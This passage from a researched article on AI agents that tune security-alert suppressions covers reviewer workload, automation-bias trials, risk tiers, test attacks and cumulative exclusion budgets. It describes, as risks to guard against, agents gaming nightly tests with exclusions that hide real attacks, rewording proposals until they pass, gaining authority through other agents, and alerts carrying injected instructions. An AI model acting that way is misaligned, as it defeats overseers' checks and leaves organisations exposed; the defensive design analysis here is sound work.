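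The runbook's examples show why a reviewer has to read closely. In one, an analyst notes that an employee may use ScreenConnect, a remote-access program, and asks to exclude events where the hostname is *not* that of a certain computer. Taken literally, this would silence the rule on every other machine. The sample exclusion covers only that employee running that program on that computer, which is probably what the analyst meant. But the commit message doesn't mention the correction, so a reviewer would have to compare the edit with the original comment to notice it. Another example excludes a network range of 65,536 addresses used for development, although the runbook's checklist warns against excluding entire subnets.

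Elastic's *Supercharge Your SOC* describes a looser arrangement. Elastic publishes "agent skills", packages that let general coding agents such as Claude and Cursor create, test and tune rules in its product. In the walkthrough, new rules appear directly in Elastic Security, with no pull request. Elastic warns that such agents use real credentials and often have all the permissions of the person running them. Whether anyone reviews a change therefore depends on what access the organization using the agent gives it.

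### Twenty hours of review a day

If an agent proposes 200 exclusions a day and each takes six minutes to review, the reviews take 20 hours. At the usual three minutes per alert, six minutes is only enough to read two unexpected alerts from the backtest. The runbook calls for two people to review each change, which would bring the total to 40 hours.

Suppose that one reviewer has six hours a day for this work, that 2 per cent of the proposals (four a day) would hide something important, and that the reviewer catches 80 per cent of those in a full review but 30 per cent when skimming. These rates are guesses, since nobody seems to have measured them for suppressions.

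| What the reviewer does | Time per proposal | Decided each day | Harmful exclusions approved each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews 60 fully and queues the rest | 6 minutes | 60 | 0.24 |
| Skims all 200 | 1.8 minutes | 200 | 2.8 |
| Approves all 200 in bulk | Seconds | 200 | 4 |

Queueing is less safe than it looks because the queue grows by 140 proposals a day. After 20 working days it contains 2,800, or about 47 days of work. Meanwhile, the noise continues and the evidence behind each proposal gets older. Somebody will then want to clear the queue, and the only quick ways to do that are skimming and bulk approval.

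Reviewers who skimmed would approve about 700 harmful exclusions in a year of 250 working days. If these lasted as long as Sigma's exclusions, about nine in ten would still be in force a year after approval.

Four reviewers could cover the 20 hours. But a company that bought the agent to save analysts' time may be reluctant to assign that many, and a faster agent would soon need more.

### What happened to code review at one company

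Software teams have already faced a similar situation. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

The main estimate of AI's effect on output is a gain of about 1.5 times at the level of use in April 2026. It comes from comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. The company's total output rose by more than that, and reviewers did not keep up.

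| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. The share of pull requests that received human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent while the total number tripled. If both figures use the same baseline, about nine times as many pull requests as before went without any human review.

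The review figures are weaker evidence than the output estimate because they are trends at one company with no comparison group, and late in the study the company deliberately began sending some changes through automatic approval. He and colleagues also chose a favourable case for AI, with no limit on spending.

The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures miss many defects and incidents. The measures would be even less reassuring in a SOC. People often notice and reverse faulty code because it breaks something, but a harmful exclusion only reduces the number of alerts in the queue, so reversals could stay rare even if review had stopped working entirely.

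Unlike ordinary code, exclusions are also short and similar to one another, so a reviewer can read one quickly, but whether it is safe depends on logs and facts about the organization that the text doesn't contain. The percentages at this company therefore can't predict what a SOC would see. The way review weakened there seems more likely to recur in a SOC. Approvals continued while comments became rarer, and the count of merged changes, which the company used to measure success, didn't reflect the change. A SOC could watch for the same pattern by tracking how often reviewers comment on, edit or reject proposals.

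Other studies of AI-written code differ on how much effort reviewers spend. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging.

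*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests. It concludes that reviewers want credible validation and a clearly accountable person. The survey did not observe how they review, and people who distrust AI-written changes can still approve them without comment when there are too many to read.

### When the model wrongly calls an attack harmless

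Time pressure is one problem, and a model's verdict can also sway a reviewer who has time to check it. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial Microsoft ran on its own product, an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspected phishing. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and had each judge 25 real emails.

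A control group of 52 people worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and knew that its "not malicious" verdicts were correct about 95 per cent of the time. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one attack falsely marked as harmless and one harmless email falsely marked as an attack. To make the false verdicts convincing, he gave each a justification that suited the email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a genuine one.

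| What the agent's verdict was | Analysts' response | With the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, wrongly | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly | Agreed it was harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly | Judged it malicious too | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw the false "harmless" verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack, even though the trial's scoring gave four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a harmless email. The false "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect. This difference matters for suppressions because every proposal to add one is a claim that some activity is harmless.

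The size of the effect is uncertain. Each queue had only one such email, so the comparison is between roughly 26 mistaken analysts out of 56 with the agent and nine out of 52 in the control group. A standard approximation puts the true difference between 12 and 46 percentage points. The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts with the agent always saw the mislabelled attack after the first five emails, while the control group saw its emails in random order. A third group had the agent's order without its verdicts, which could have separated the two effects, but Bono's table of errors omits that group.

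The agent still made analysts more accurate on average. Each queue had 20 emails that the agent labelled harmless, 19 of them correctly. The percentages in the table imply that analysts with the agent would judge about 17 of the 20 correctly, compared with 13 for the control group, but would miss the one attack far more often. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to this risk. The same caution applies to Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025), in which analysts using one vendor's tool, Dropzone AI, worked 45 to 61 per cent faster and 22 to 29 per cent more accurately in simulated investigations.

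Bono concludes that analysts add little by checking emails the agent has judged harmless, and that the agent should close those emails itself. That may be reasonable for one email at a time, but a mistaken exclusion hides every later event that meets its conditions. If reviewers add little when they read a verdict and its explanation, it seems better to change what they read first. According to Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent*, the same agent now also handles, in preview, some identity and cloud alerts, which are closer to the alerts that SOCs suppress.

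In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, analysts overruled the assistant's verdict on seven tickets and caught it naming a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. In all seven cases, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The researchers take these corrections as a sign of vigilance, but no analyst overturned a "benign" verdict, so the study doesn't show that analysts would catch the kind of error that Bono planted.

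SOC staff seem aware of the danger. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than hallucination, though many still wanted to adopt the tools because of competitive pressure. The paper proposes a future experiment on analysts under time pressure, with and without a model's help, which would be closer than Bono's trial to the situation of someone with 200 proposals to clear.

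#### Approvals that train the next verdict

Over-reliance can also corrupt the data that a team uses to judge its agent. In a post about its own SOC, Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts from its triage agents rose from 60 to 92 per cent after the agents received more context, including how analysts had closed alerts from the same rule over the past 30 days. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it measures agreement with analysts, because Elastic counts a verdict as correct when it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case.

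At 60 per cent, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries. After the improvement, Elastic added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closing notes and closes the case in one click. If the agents call an intruder's command harmless and a busy analyst clicks the button, the dashboard records a correct verdict. The next time the rule fires, the agents read that case as an example of harmless activity, and their instructions tell them to treat the analyst's choice as the truth.

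The agents' reports also recommend how to tune the rule, so a few careless one-click closures could become the evidence for an exclusion. Elastic does not report that this has happened, and its analysts can mark a verdict as wrong and explain why. A team could guard against it by leaving one-click closures out of the evidence for a proposed exclusion, and by having a second analyst investigate a random sample of closed cases without seeing the agent's verdict.

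### Cutting the number of proposals

The simplest way to give each proposal more attention is to have fewer of them. The table continues the example of 200 proposals a day, with invented numbers.

| Step | Left to review | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 proposals | 20 hours |
| Software rejects 40 that are incomplete or too broad | 160 proposals | 16 hours |
| The team groups 100 that share ten causes, at 15 minutes a group | 10 groups and 60 single proposals | 8.5 hours |
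| The agent drops 30 that would remove two alerts a month or fewer | 10 groups and 30 single proposals | 5.5 hours |

One reviewer can now do the work in the six hours available. No study seems to have tested any of these steps on suppressions, so the case for them is based on reasoning.

Automatic rejection works only if the software checks records that the model didn't write, such as the owner's message. The software should also limit resubmissions, because otherwise the model may keep rewording a proposal until it passes.

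Grouping alerts is useful when one change has caused many of them. If a new version of the backup tool triggers five rules on 12 servers, the agent might open 60 pull requests, and a reviewer would have to ask the storage team about the same update 60 times. *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* suggests using machine learning to group similar false positives and then propose exclusions for each group. However, the proposed exclusion could match only what the alerts share, such as the service account, and hide far more than the original 60 exclusions would. It is safer to keep the narrow conditions, group only the review, and backtest all the exclusions together. An alert that differs from the others in its group should get its own review, since an intruder's command could be grouped with similar backup alerts.

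The threshold of two alerts a month is based on the time an exclusion saves. An exclusion at that threshold saves six minutes of work a month, so it takes a month to recover the time spent on a six-minute review. Renewals and upkeep take more time, and the exclusion adds some risk for as long as it lasts.

A limit on open proposals keeps the workload from growing again. If the agent can have at most 60 open and the reviewer decides 60 a day, a proposal waits about a day, whereas the unlimited queue in the earlier example reached 47 days in a month. The agent has to put forward its most useful proposals first, and some noise lasts longer as a result. The limit should rise only when the team adds reviewers. He and colleagues similarly recommend planning review capacity alongside output, setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may go through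 without human review. Their study documents the shortfall but does not test these recommendations.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on people who use automated advice. Explanations can make people rely too much on a system, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. These findings come from other tasks, so they only indirectly support the changes to the review described below.

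One suggestion is to attach a backtest, run outside the model, to each proposed suppression. For the exclusion that tested only the launcher's path and signer, the backtest would list the 16 unrelated alerts with links to the log records, and a reviewer could see in minutes that administrators sometimes run the launcher by hand. A paragraph from the model on why the backups are safe gives the reviewer nothing to check. The program that runs the backtest should choose the period and the data, since the model could pick a week with few alerts.

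The order of information on the review screen also matters. The screen could first show the events the exclusion would hide, ask the reviewer to record whether they look harmless, and only then show the model's explanation. This takes longer, so a team might do it for broad exclusions and a random sample of the others.

#### A second model that argues against the change

A team could also have a second model argue against each proposal. The nearest evidence is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tested AIDA, an alert-sorting agent that divides each investigation into separate roles, on 1,247 alerts. AIDA caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five earlier approaches had missed. It reversed its initial conclusion on 31 alerts, correctly each time.

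All 31 reversals, however, concerned harmless alerts that AIDA had first planned to pass to an analyst, so they show that a challenge can prevent false alarms. Reviewing a suppression requires a challenger that can overturn a wrong "harmless" verdict, and none of the 31 cases tested that. Even for false alarms, 31 successes without a failure are consistent with an error rate of up to about 10 per cent. AIDA's better detection may come more from its searches, since it always retrieved some log records before deciding on an attack.

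A second model that can only object to proposed suppressions should help somewhat, because a mistaken objection leaves some noise in the queue but can't hide an attack. Mistakes in reviewing alerts can have the opposite effect. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a SOC in which a person who recognises 90 per cent of attacks reviews the system's alerts. In its calculations, false alarms fall sharply as review expands to cover every alert, but the share of attacks detected drops from 97 to 89 per cent because the person sometimes dismisses a real one.

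That advantage disappears if the reviewer relaxes because the second model raised no objection. The screen should therefore show objections but not present their absence as approval. The second model may also miss the same problems as the first, particularly if both come from the same vendor and read the same alerts, which may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. Elastic gives one of its triage agents no tools and says this stops injected text from overriding the agent's behaviour. The agent can't act on such text, but the text could still affect the analysis it passes to the next agent.

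It would help to have the second model write a made-up attack record, like those a team writes to test its own exclusions, instead of a general critique. The team's software could then run the record through the rule with and without the exclusion. If the exclusion removes the alert, the reviewer has a concrete example to weigh. If it doesn't, the software can discard the objection without taking up anyone's time.

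### Planting bad proposals to test reviewers

None of these measures shows whether reviewers are catching bad proposals. A team can find out by planting some, as Bono did with false verdicts. His trial shows that planted errors can be used to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but he did not test whether planting them makes reviewers more careful.

Each planted proposal should contain a known flaw of a kind the team worries about:

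- a condition on the file name `bkrun.exe` without its path;
- a claim that the owner confirmed the activity, with no message from the owner;
- an unexplained event among the alerts that the backtest lists.

The flaws should vary in how hard they are to spot. If they are all obvious, reviewers will score well and learn little. The planted proposals should also look like the agent's other drafts, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

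The deployment program must block a planted proposal even if someone approves it. It can do this by checking a list that reviewers can't see. The audit trail should record the planted proposal as a test, so that a later investigator doesn't mistake it for a real change. Reviewers should know that the team plants proposals, but not which ones.

Reviewing two proposals with planted flaws takes 12 minutes a day and covers 40 proposals over 20 working days. If reviewers catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 60 to 86 per cent. This estimate is too imprecise to rank individual reviewers, but it can show that a team catches far fewer flaws than it assumed. It applies only to the kinds of flaw the team thought to plant.

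The results can also replace the guess behind the six-minute review. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted proposals on days when they decide 40, but only 50 per cent on days when they decide 100. That would give the team a reason to keep the daily limit near 40, however many proposals the agent can produce.

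## Limits on a model that applies changes itself

If reviewers can decide only 40 proposals a day, a team may want its agent to apply some of the others without waiting for review. The safest changes to apply this way are those that hide little and end soon. The invented company could sort the agent's changes into three tiers, though another team might reasonably choose different thresholds.

| Tier | What qualifies | What happens |
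|---|---|---|
| Automatic | An exclusion on one rule for named machines, accounts and protected files, lasting up to seven days, for activity that a person has already approved elsewhere | It takes effect at once, and the audit trail records it |
| Delayed | An equally narrow exclusion for activity that nobody has reviewed, lasting up to 30 days | It takes effect after two working days unless someone objects |
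| Approval | A broad exclusion, any exclusion on the only rule for an attack technique, a disabled rule, or anything the software can't classify | Nothing changes until a person approves it |

When one of the 12 backup servers is under repair, its backups run on a standby server that the existing exclusion doesn't cover. The agent proposes a seven-day copy of the exclusion for the standby server only. The programs, account and script match the ones a reviewer approved in March, so the change belongs in the automatic tier. If the agent is wrong, an intruder could use the backup service on one more server for a week without triggering this rule.

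The quarterly archive on the finance server belongs in the delayed tier, because nobody has reviewed it. On 22 June the agent proposes an exclusion for 29 June to 2 July and notifies the SOC and the server's owner. Either can stop the change without giving a reason. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, as it was with Microsoft's built-in tuning rules. If nobody opens the notice, the change should therefore move to the approval tier. The team should also limit how many changes are waiting, since people will ignore 50 notices a day.

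The agent might instead propose excluding `bkrun.exe` by name on every machine, or disabling the rule. Either change would remove all the backup alerts but would also hide other activity, so it needs a person's approval. Even a narrow exclusion needs approval if no other rule covers the technique. Entries in central filters and shared lists should need approval too.

### Why software has to assign the tier

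The agent should not choose the risk tier for its own changes. If it mistakes an intruder's commands for part of a backup, it will write an exclusion for them, and the same mistake will lead it to rate the exclusion as low-risk, which lets it through. Attackers can influence what alerts contain, so they may be able to influence both the exclusion and its rating.

Some evidence suggests that a model can be bad at ranking alerts by risk. *CT0* (2026) tested a model built for security work on 1.59 million stored alerts, combined into 47,064 groups. The model could pass about a quarter of the groups to people. Its choices included 6.0 per cent of the groups linked to attacks, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance and 42.4 per cent for a ranking that used only alert counts. The model saw only the type of alert and a rough count, and an agent that can search the logs might do much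 better. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a model's risk ratings are useful before testing them.

The tier should therefore depend on facts that ordinary software can check. The agent's login can read alerts and submit proposals, but only the deployment program can change live settings. For each proposal, that program:

1. reads the conditions and applies the earlier tests of breadth and attacker cost;
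2. checks the duration, and whether another rule covers the technique;
3. runs a backtest;
4. assigns the strictest tier that any of these results requires.

If the program can't interpret a condition, the proposal goes to a person. The agent must not be able to edit the program, its thresholds or the rules that raise alerts about suppression changes.

Sosnowski's industry analyst report, *The Future of Detection Engineering in Security Operations*, similarly recommends separating permission to read from permission to write. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide to how independently security agents may act, sets a level for each kind of action, such as reading, changing or deleting. If neither the product's settings nor a manual check can enforce a level, the guide tells teams to lower it. It also forbids an agent to gain authority through another agent, so an agent that may only draft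 suppressions must not get one applied by passing it to an agent that can apply it.

The guide is stricter about agents that read untrusted content. It recommends human approval for any action whose mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse, or tighter limits if the agent must act alone. An agent that tunes detection rules reads such content constantly, so a cautious team could reasonably decide against an automatic tier. A team that wants one needs the further limits below.

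### From trial period to automatic reversal

The agent should start with a trial period in which it only records the alerts it would have suppressed. Analysts still receive every alert, without knowing which ones the agent would have suppressed, and a program compares their verdicts with the agent's list. If analysts escalate an alert on that list, the team has found a harmful suppression before it took effect.

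A trial in which the agent would have hidden no attacks may show little if few attacks occurred, however many alerts there were. If there were ten attacks and the agent would have hidden none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (the upper 95 per cent bound). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on filtering alerts, gives 2 per cent as a typical limit on missed threats for filters in production. To show with the same confidence that an agent meets that limit, a team would need 149 attacks without a miss. Few companies see that many, so most of the attacks would have to be tests. They would also need to vary, since 149 copies of one attack would show only how the agent handles that attack.

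The team should repeat the trial when the vendor changes the model, because the new version may behave differently. Replaying stored alerts would make this quicker.

After the trial, the team can release each exclusion in stages. An exclusion for 12 servers might apply to one typical server for a week before it applies to the rest. A week without alerts on that server is weak evidence that the exclusion is safe, because a harmful exclusion would suppress alerts too. Staging helps mainly because the other 11 servers still raise alerts during that week, and an intruder who uses the backup service across the company would probably trigger one of those alerts.

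By default, the agent's exclusions could end after seven days unless a person renews them. The deployment program should count a new exclusion as a renewal if it would hide mostly the same events as an old one. Otherwise, the agent could write the same exclusion again each week. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* sets an expiry date for the agent's authority too. After that date, a person must approve every action until the manager responsible for the agent reviews its record and renews its authority.

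A daily cap limits the damage from a faulty model version or a run of misleading alerts. With a cap of 20 automatic changes a day, each lasting seven days, no more than 140 can be in force at once. The program should count each excluded value as one change, so an exclusion listing 50 servers counts as 50. Otherwise, the agent could stay under the cap by making each change larger. If the agent reaches the cap, someone should find out why so much activity suddenly needs excluding.

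The last of these limits is automatic reversal. Every night, a separate program sends made-up attack records through the live rules and runs a few harmless imitations of attacks on real machines. If an expected alert doesn't reach the queue, the program responds in steps:

1. It removes every change the agent has made since the test last passed.
2. It repeats the test. If the alert still doesn't appear, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in missing logs, and the program calls an engineer.
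3. If the alert does appear, the program runs the affected rules over the stored logs and puts the alerts that the removed changes had hidden into the queue.
4. It stops the agent from making automatic changes until a person has found the one responsible.

Removing every recent change brings back some alerts on harmless activity, but it is faster than searching for the faulty change while an attack may be under way. The agent should not have access to the tests. If it did, it could write an exclusion that lets the test attack trigger an alert but hides similar attacks.

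### A cumulative budget for many small exclusions

These limits would still allow a large loss of coverage through small steps. Suppose a check approves any exclusion that hides no more than 0.1 per cent of a rule's past matches, and the rule eventually has 500 of them. The total depends on how much they overlap:

- If they overlap only by chance, each leaves 99.9 per cent of matches visible. Together they leave 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent, and hide about 39 per cent.
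- If no two hide the same event, they hide 500 × 0.1 = 50 per cent.
- If they all hide the same events, they hide only 0.1 per cent.

The real figure will probably be near the top of this range, because the agent writes each new exclusion for alerts that the earlier ones did not remove.

Five hundred additions is far more than people usually make. No Sigma rule that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied had more than 32. The daily cap and seven-day expiry would limit automatic additions to 140 at a time, but if all 140 applied to one rule, they could still hide 13 or 14 per cent of its matches. Renewals and delayed changes would add to that.

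A cumulative budget limits the total instead. For each rule, the program needs two sets of events from a fixed period of stored logs:

- *M*, all the events that the rule matches with every suppression switched off;
- *H*, the events in *M* that at least one standing suppression hides.

The hidden share is |*H*| / |*M*|, where the bars mean the number of events in the set. The program counts each event once, however many suppressions hide it. When the agent proposes another exclusion, the program adds the events that exclusion would hide to *H* and recalculates the share. If the new share exceeds the budget, a person must approve the proposal.

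*M* has to include events that are already suppressed. If the program compared each proposal only with the alerts that still appear, the agent could hide another 0.1 per cent of them each time without reaching a limit.

This simple version can block a good exclusion. In the March backtest, the narrowest exclusion was a good one, but it hid 1,590 of the PowerShell rule's 1,640 alerts, or 97 per cent, which is more than any useful budget would allow. The program should therefore leave events that a person has agreed to hide out of both sets. That leaves 50 events, of which a budget of 20 per cent would let the agent hide ten.

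Suppose the agent proposes three exclusions, one for each of these groups: the ten backups on the standby server, the seven alerts from laptops and the nine from administrators running the launcher by hand. Each exclusion hides no more than 20 per cent of the 50 events, so checking each change separately would let all three through. Together they hide 26 events, or 52 per cent. Under the cumulative budget, the first exclusion uses up the allowance and the other two go to a reviewer.

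#### The budget for an attack technique

Several rules may cover one technique, so an event that one rule misses can still raise an alert from another. For each technique, the program therefore collects every event that at least one of the technique's rules matches when suppressions are off. It counts an event as lost only if suppressions hide it from every rule that matched it. The technique's share is the number of lost events divided by the number collected.

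Budgets for individual rules can't replace this calculation. Suppose two rules cover a technique and each matched 100 events last quarter, including 90 that both matched. If each rule's exclusions hide the ten events that only that rule catches, each rule loses 10 per cent of its matches, but 20 of the technique's 110 events, or 18 per cent, go undetected. If each rule's exclusions hide a different ten of the 90 shared events, no events go undetected, because the other rule still catches them.

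In the Sigma collection, the median technique has three rules. 84 techniques have only one rule and 115 have two to four, so exclusions could easily remove most of the overlap. Errors in the technique labels also affect the calculation.

Both budgets measure past matches, most of which are harmless, so hiding 20 per cent of them could hide anywhere from none of the attacks to all of them. The program should therefore repeat the calculation with a varied set of test attacks, and count those that raise an alert with suppressions off but not with them on. A sensible budget for automatic changes is zero missed test attacks.

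The program should recalculate the shares every night, because they change with the company's activity. If a rule goes over budget without a new exclusion, the program can remove the agent's newest exclusions. No published evidence establishes the right size for a budget, so a team would have to start low and adjust it.

Splunk's tool for tuning detections shows the projected fall in alert volume as a user adds exclusions. A budget limits a similar figure, but in Splunk's tool a larger fall looks like progress.

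### Learning from a history with gaps

An agent that learns from closed cases learns only from alerts that reached analysts. Suppose a rule raises 400 alerts a month, four of them from real attacks, and the agent adds an exclusion that hides half the alerts, including two of the four from attacks. Attacks still make up 1 per cent of the 200 alerts analysts see, so the record contains no sign of the loss. When the exclusion comes up for renewal, the agent can correctly report that nobody has confirmed an attack in the excluded activity since the exclusion began.

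After an agent suppresses some alerts, it can move on to those that remain. Ballmer (2026), in *Agentic AI Security*, demonstrates security company LimaCharlie's product by asking an agent to suppress alerts from the three noisiest rules, but only if it is highly confident that the alerts are harmless. If a team ran this prompt every week, there would always be three noisiest rules, however few alerts remained. Each round would also leave fewer counterexamples in the agent's history.

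Sosnowski calls this kind of problem "feedback-loop overfitting" and warns that automatic tuning can quietly change thresholds and suppressions. He recommends monitoring signs of missed attacks as well as the burden of false positives. A team can also keep suppressed events in the agent's history with the verdict "unknown", so that they stay on record and the agent doesn't treat them as harmless. A holdout would supply real verdicts for some of them. The agent's own decisions to close alerts should not count as evidence.

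Attackers can influence the content of alerts, so they may also be able to influence what the agent learns to treat as normal. According to Ndichu and colleagues, studies of alert filters in production seldom report defences against manipulation. Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement, such as the cap and the budget, would still apply if an attacker had misled it.

### What published designs say about tuning

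*The Maturity Matrix*, a framework for using AI in detection engineering, rates teams from level 0 to level 3 in ten areas. For tuning, people approve the AI's recommendations at level 2, and level 3 is "continuous AI-driven tuning". According to the framework's *Maturity Levels* page, people still approve agents' pull requests at level 3, but agents also continuously tune live rules, so it is unclear whether a suppression at that level needs a person's approval.

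The framework is clearer about what a team needs before it gives agents more freedom. At level 3, automatic tests can block a release and the team has practised reversing changes. *Maturity Levels* warns that a team with advanced rule writing but no evaluation will ship unsafe detections quickly. But its example of a change to reverse is a new rule that floods the queue. A harmful suppression causes no flood, so the team needs a test to know that it should reverse the suppression.

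*Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, another page of the framework, comes closer to addressing accumulated exclusions. It warns against narrowing a rule until it hardly ever fires and against tuning rules one at a time without an overall view, but it doesn't limit the total number of exclusions. It also recommends feeding results from live rules back to the agent, which would help only if the results included suppressed events.

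*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) is a system for responding to intruders who move between machines with stolen logins. Its controls are more detailed, with three tiers of permission. The system can gather information by itself. It can take reversible actions, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second model has checked the evidence. It needs a person's approval for actions the researchers class as irreversible, such as disconnecting a machine.

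The paper is inconsistent about whether the system can apply a suppression automatically. A suppression is a reversible change to configuration. One passage would let the system make reversible changes itself, but another requires human approval for every change to infrastructure or configuration.

Reversibility is also a poor basis for deciding which suppressions need approval. By that test, disabling a detection rule would be low-risk because a person can re-enable it in seconds, but re-enabling it doesn't stop an intruder who got in while it was off. A better test, from the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, is whether the team can undo an action faster than the damage spreads. It also points out that people can correct a wrong change only after they notice it.

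Other parts of SENTINEL-RL carry over more easily:

| Control in SENTINEL-RL | Equivalent for suppressions |
|---|---|
| An append-only ledger of each action, its evidence and the version of the policy that chose it | The audit trail |
| A reversal script for every proposed action | Removal of the exclusion, plus a search for what it hid |
| A simulated network that tests an action for side effects | A backtest and test attacks |
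| A minimum detection rate that each new version must meet | A repeat of the trial for each new model |
| A switch that returns the system to basic rules | A switch that removes all the agent's suppressions |

In tests on stored data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, SENTINEL-RL found 87 per cent of the labelled attack events. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also measured its speed, but not whether the tiers prevented harmful actions. They designed the controls for responding to attacks, so there is no evidence yet on how well those controls would work for tuning.

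### The dispute over autonomy

Ballmer argues for letting an agent do everything. In the demonstration, the agent investigates the noisy rules, writes the suppressions, applies them and checks that they work. Ballmer says this takes seconds, while an analyst would need most of an hour. The final check confirms that the alerts have stopped, but not that the rules would still catch an attack.

Straka, in *The key of AI*, describes a more limited arrangement at Red Canary, a company that monitors customers' systems. Customers write instructions in plain language, such as which activity they expect, and each instruction is reviewed. An agent then decides whether a threat matches the instructions and should stay hidden. Customers can read what the agent suppressed and why, and Red Canary can override an instruction if it suspects a real threat. The company reports that early customers saw up to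 80 per cent fewer false positives in identity detections.

Other vendors keep people in charge of each change. Expel's *New Ruxie power-up* describes an agent that drafts new detection rules and sends every draft to an expert. The case for review seems at least as strong for suppressions, because a mistaken suppression is harder to notice than a mistaken rule.

Dropzone AI's *You Don't Have to Choose Between Alert Overload and Missing Real-World Attacks* argues against much of this tuning, on the grounds that engineers can make their rules more sensitive without overloading the SOC if agents investigate every alert. The company sells such agents, but the argument has some merit, since an agent's wrong verdict affects only one alert, not every later match as a bad suppression would. However, the agent would have to investigate the same 400 backup alerts every week, and if it closed them without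 showing them to anyone, it would still be suppressing them.

Leaving noise in place also wastes time. The backup alerts take 20 hours a week, so waiting eight weeks for a trial to finish would waste 160 hours, while a two-day delay would waste about six. The quarterly archive produces 20 alerts a quarter, and even a full quarter's delay would waste only an hour. The case for automatic changes is therefore strongest when the noise is heavy and the exclusion is narrow.

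Noise can also lead people to miss attacks. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on using several agents to sort alerts, cites the breach of the retailer Target, where security software had raised alerts, as an example. Supporters of autonomy can fairly say that a model should be compared with tired analysts, not with perfect detection. But Ndichu and colleagues emphasise that a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, while the damage from a hidden attack has no upper limit.

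Results from live systems could show which risk is greater, but no one appears to have reported how many attacks a deployed system missed after automatic tuning. Neither Ballmer nor Straka gives a figure. The sample dashboard in *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* shows 12 of 15 tuning changes as automated and a 72 per cent fall in the false-positive rate, but these numbers are illustrative and the dashboard doesn't include missed attacks.

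The nearest evidence concerns verdicts on existing alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that missed 14 of the 475 real attacks among 794 cases, or about 3 per cent. The paper says human analysts usually miss 10 to 15 per cent, but its only source for this is "SOC operational data". A survey by Ndichu and colleagues lists a 2021 system by Ban, a co-author of the survey, that recognised 99.6 per cent of highly critical alerts in one organisation. *CORTEX* cites another system that closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts and reportedly misses few real ones. None of these results shows what happens after a verdict becomes a standing exclusion.

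A team could measure this on its own network by running the same test attacks before and after turning on automatic tuning. It should count the attacks that analysts recognise, not just the alerts that appear, so that the comparison accounts for attacks they overlook in a noisy queue.
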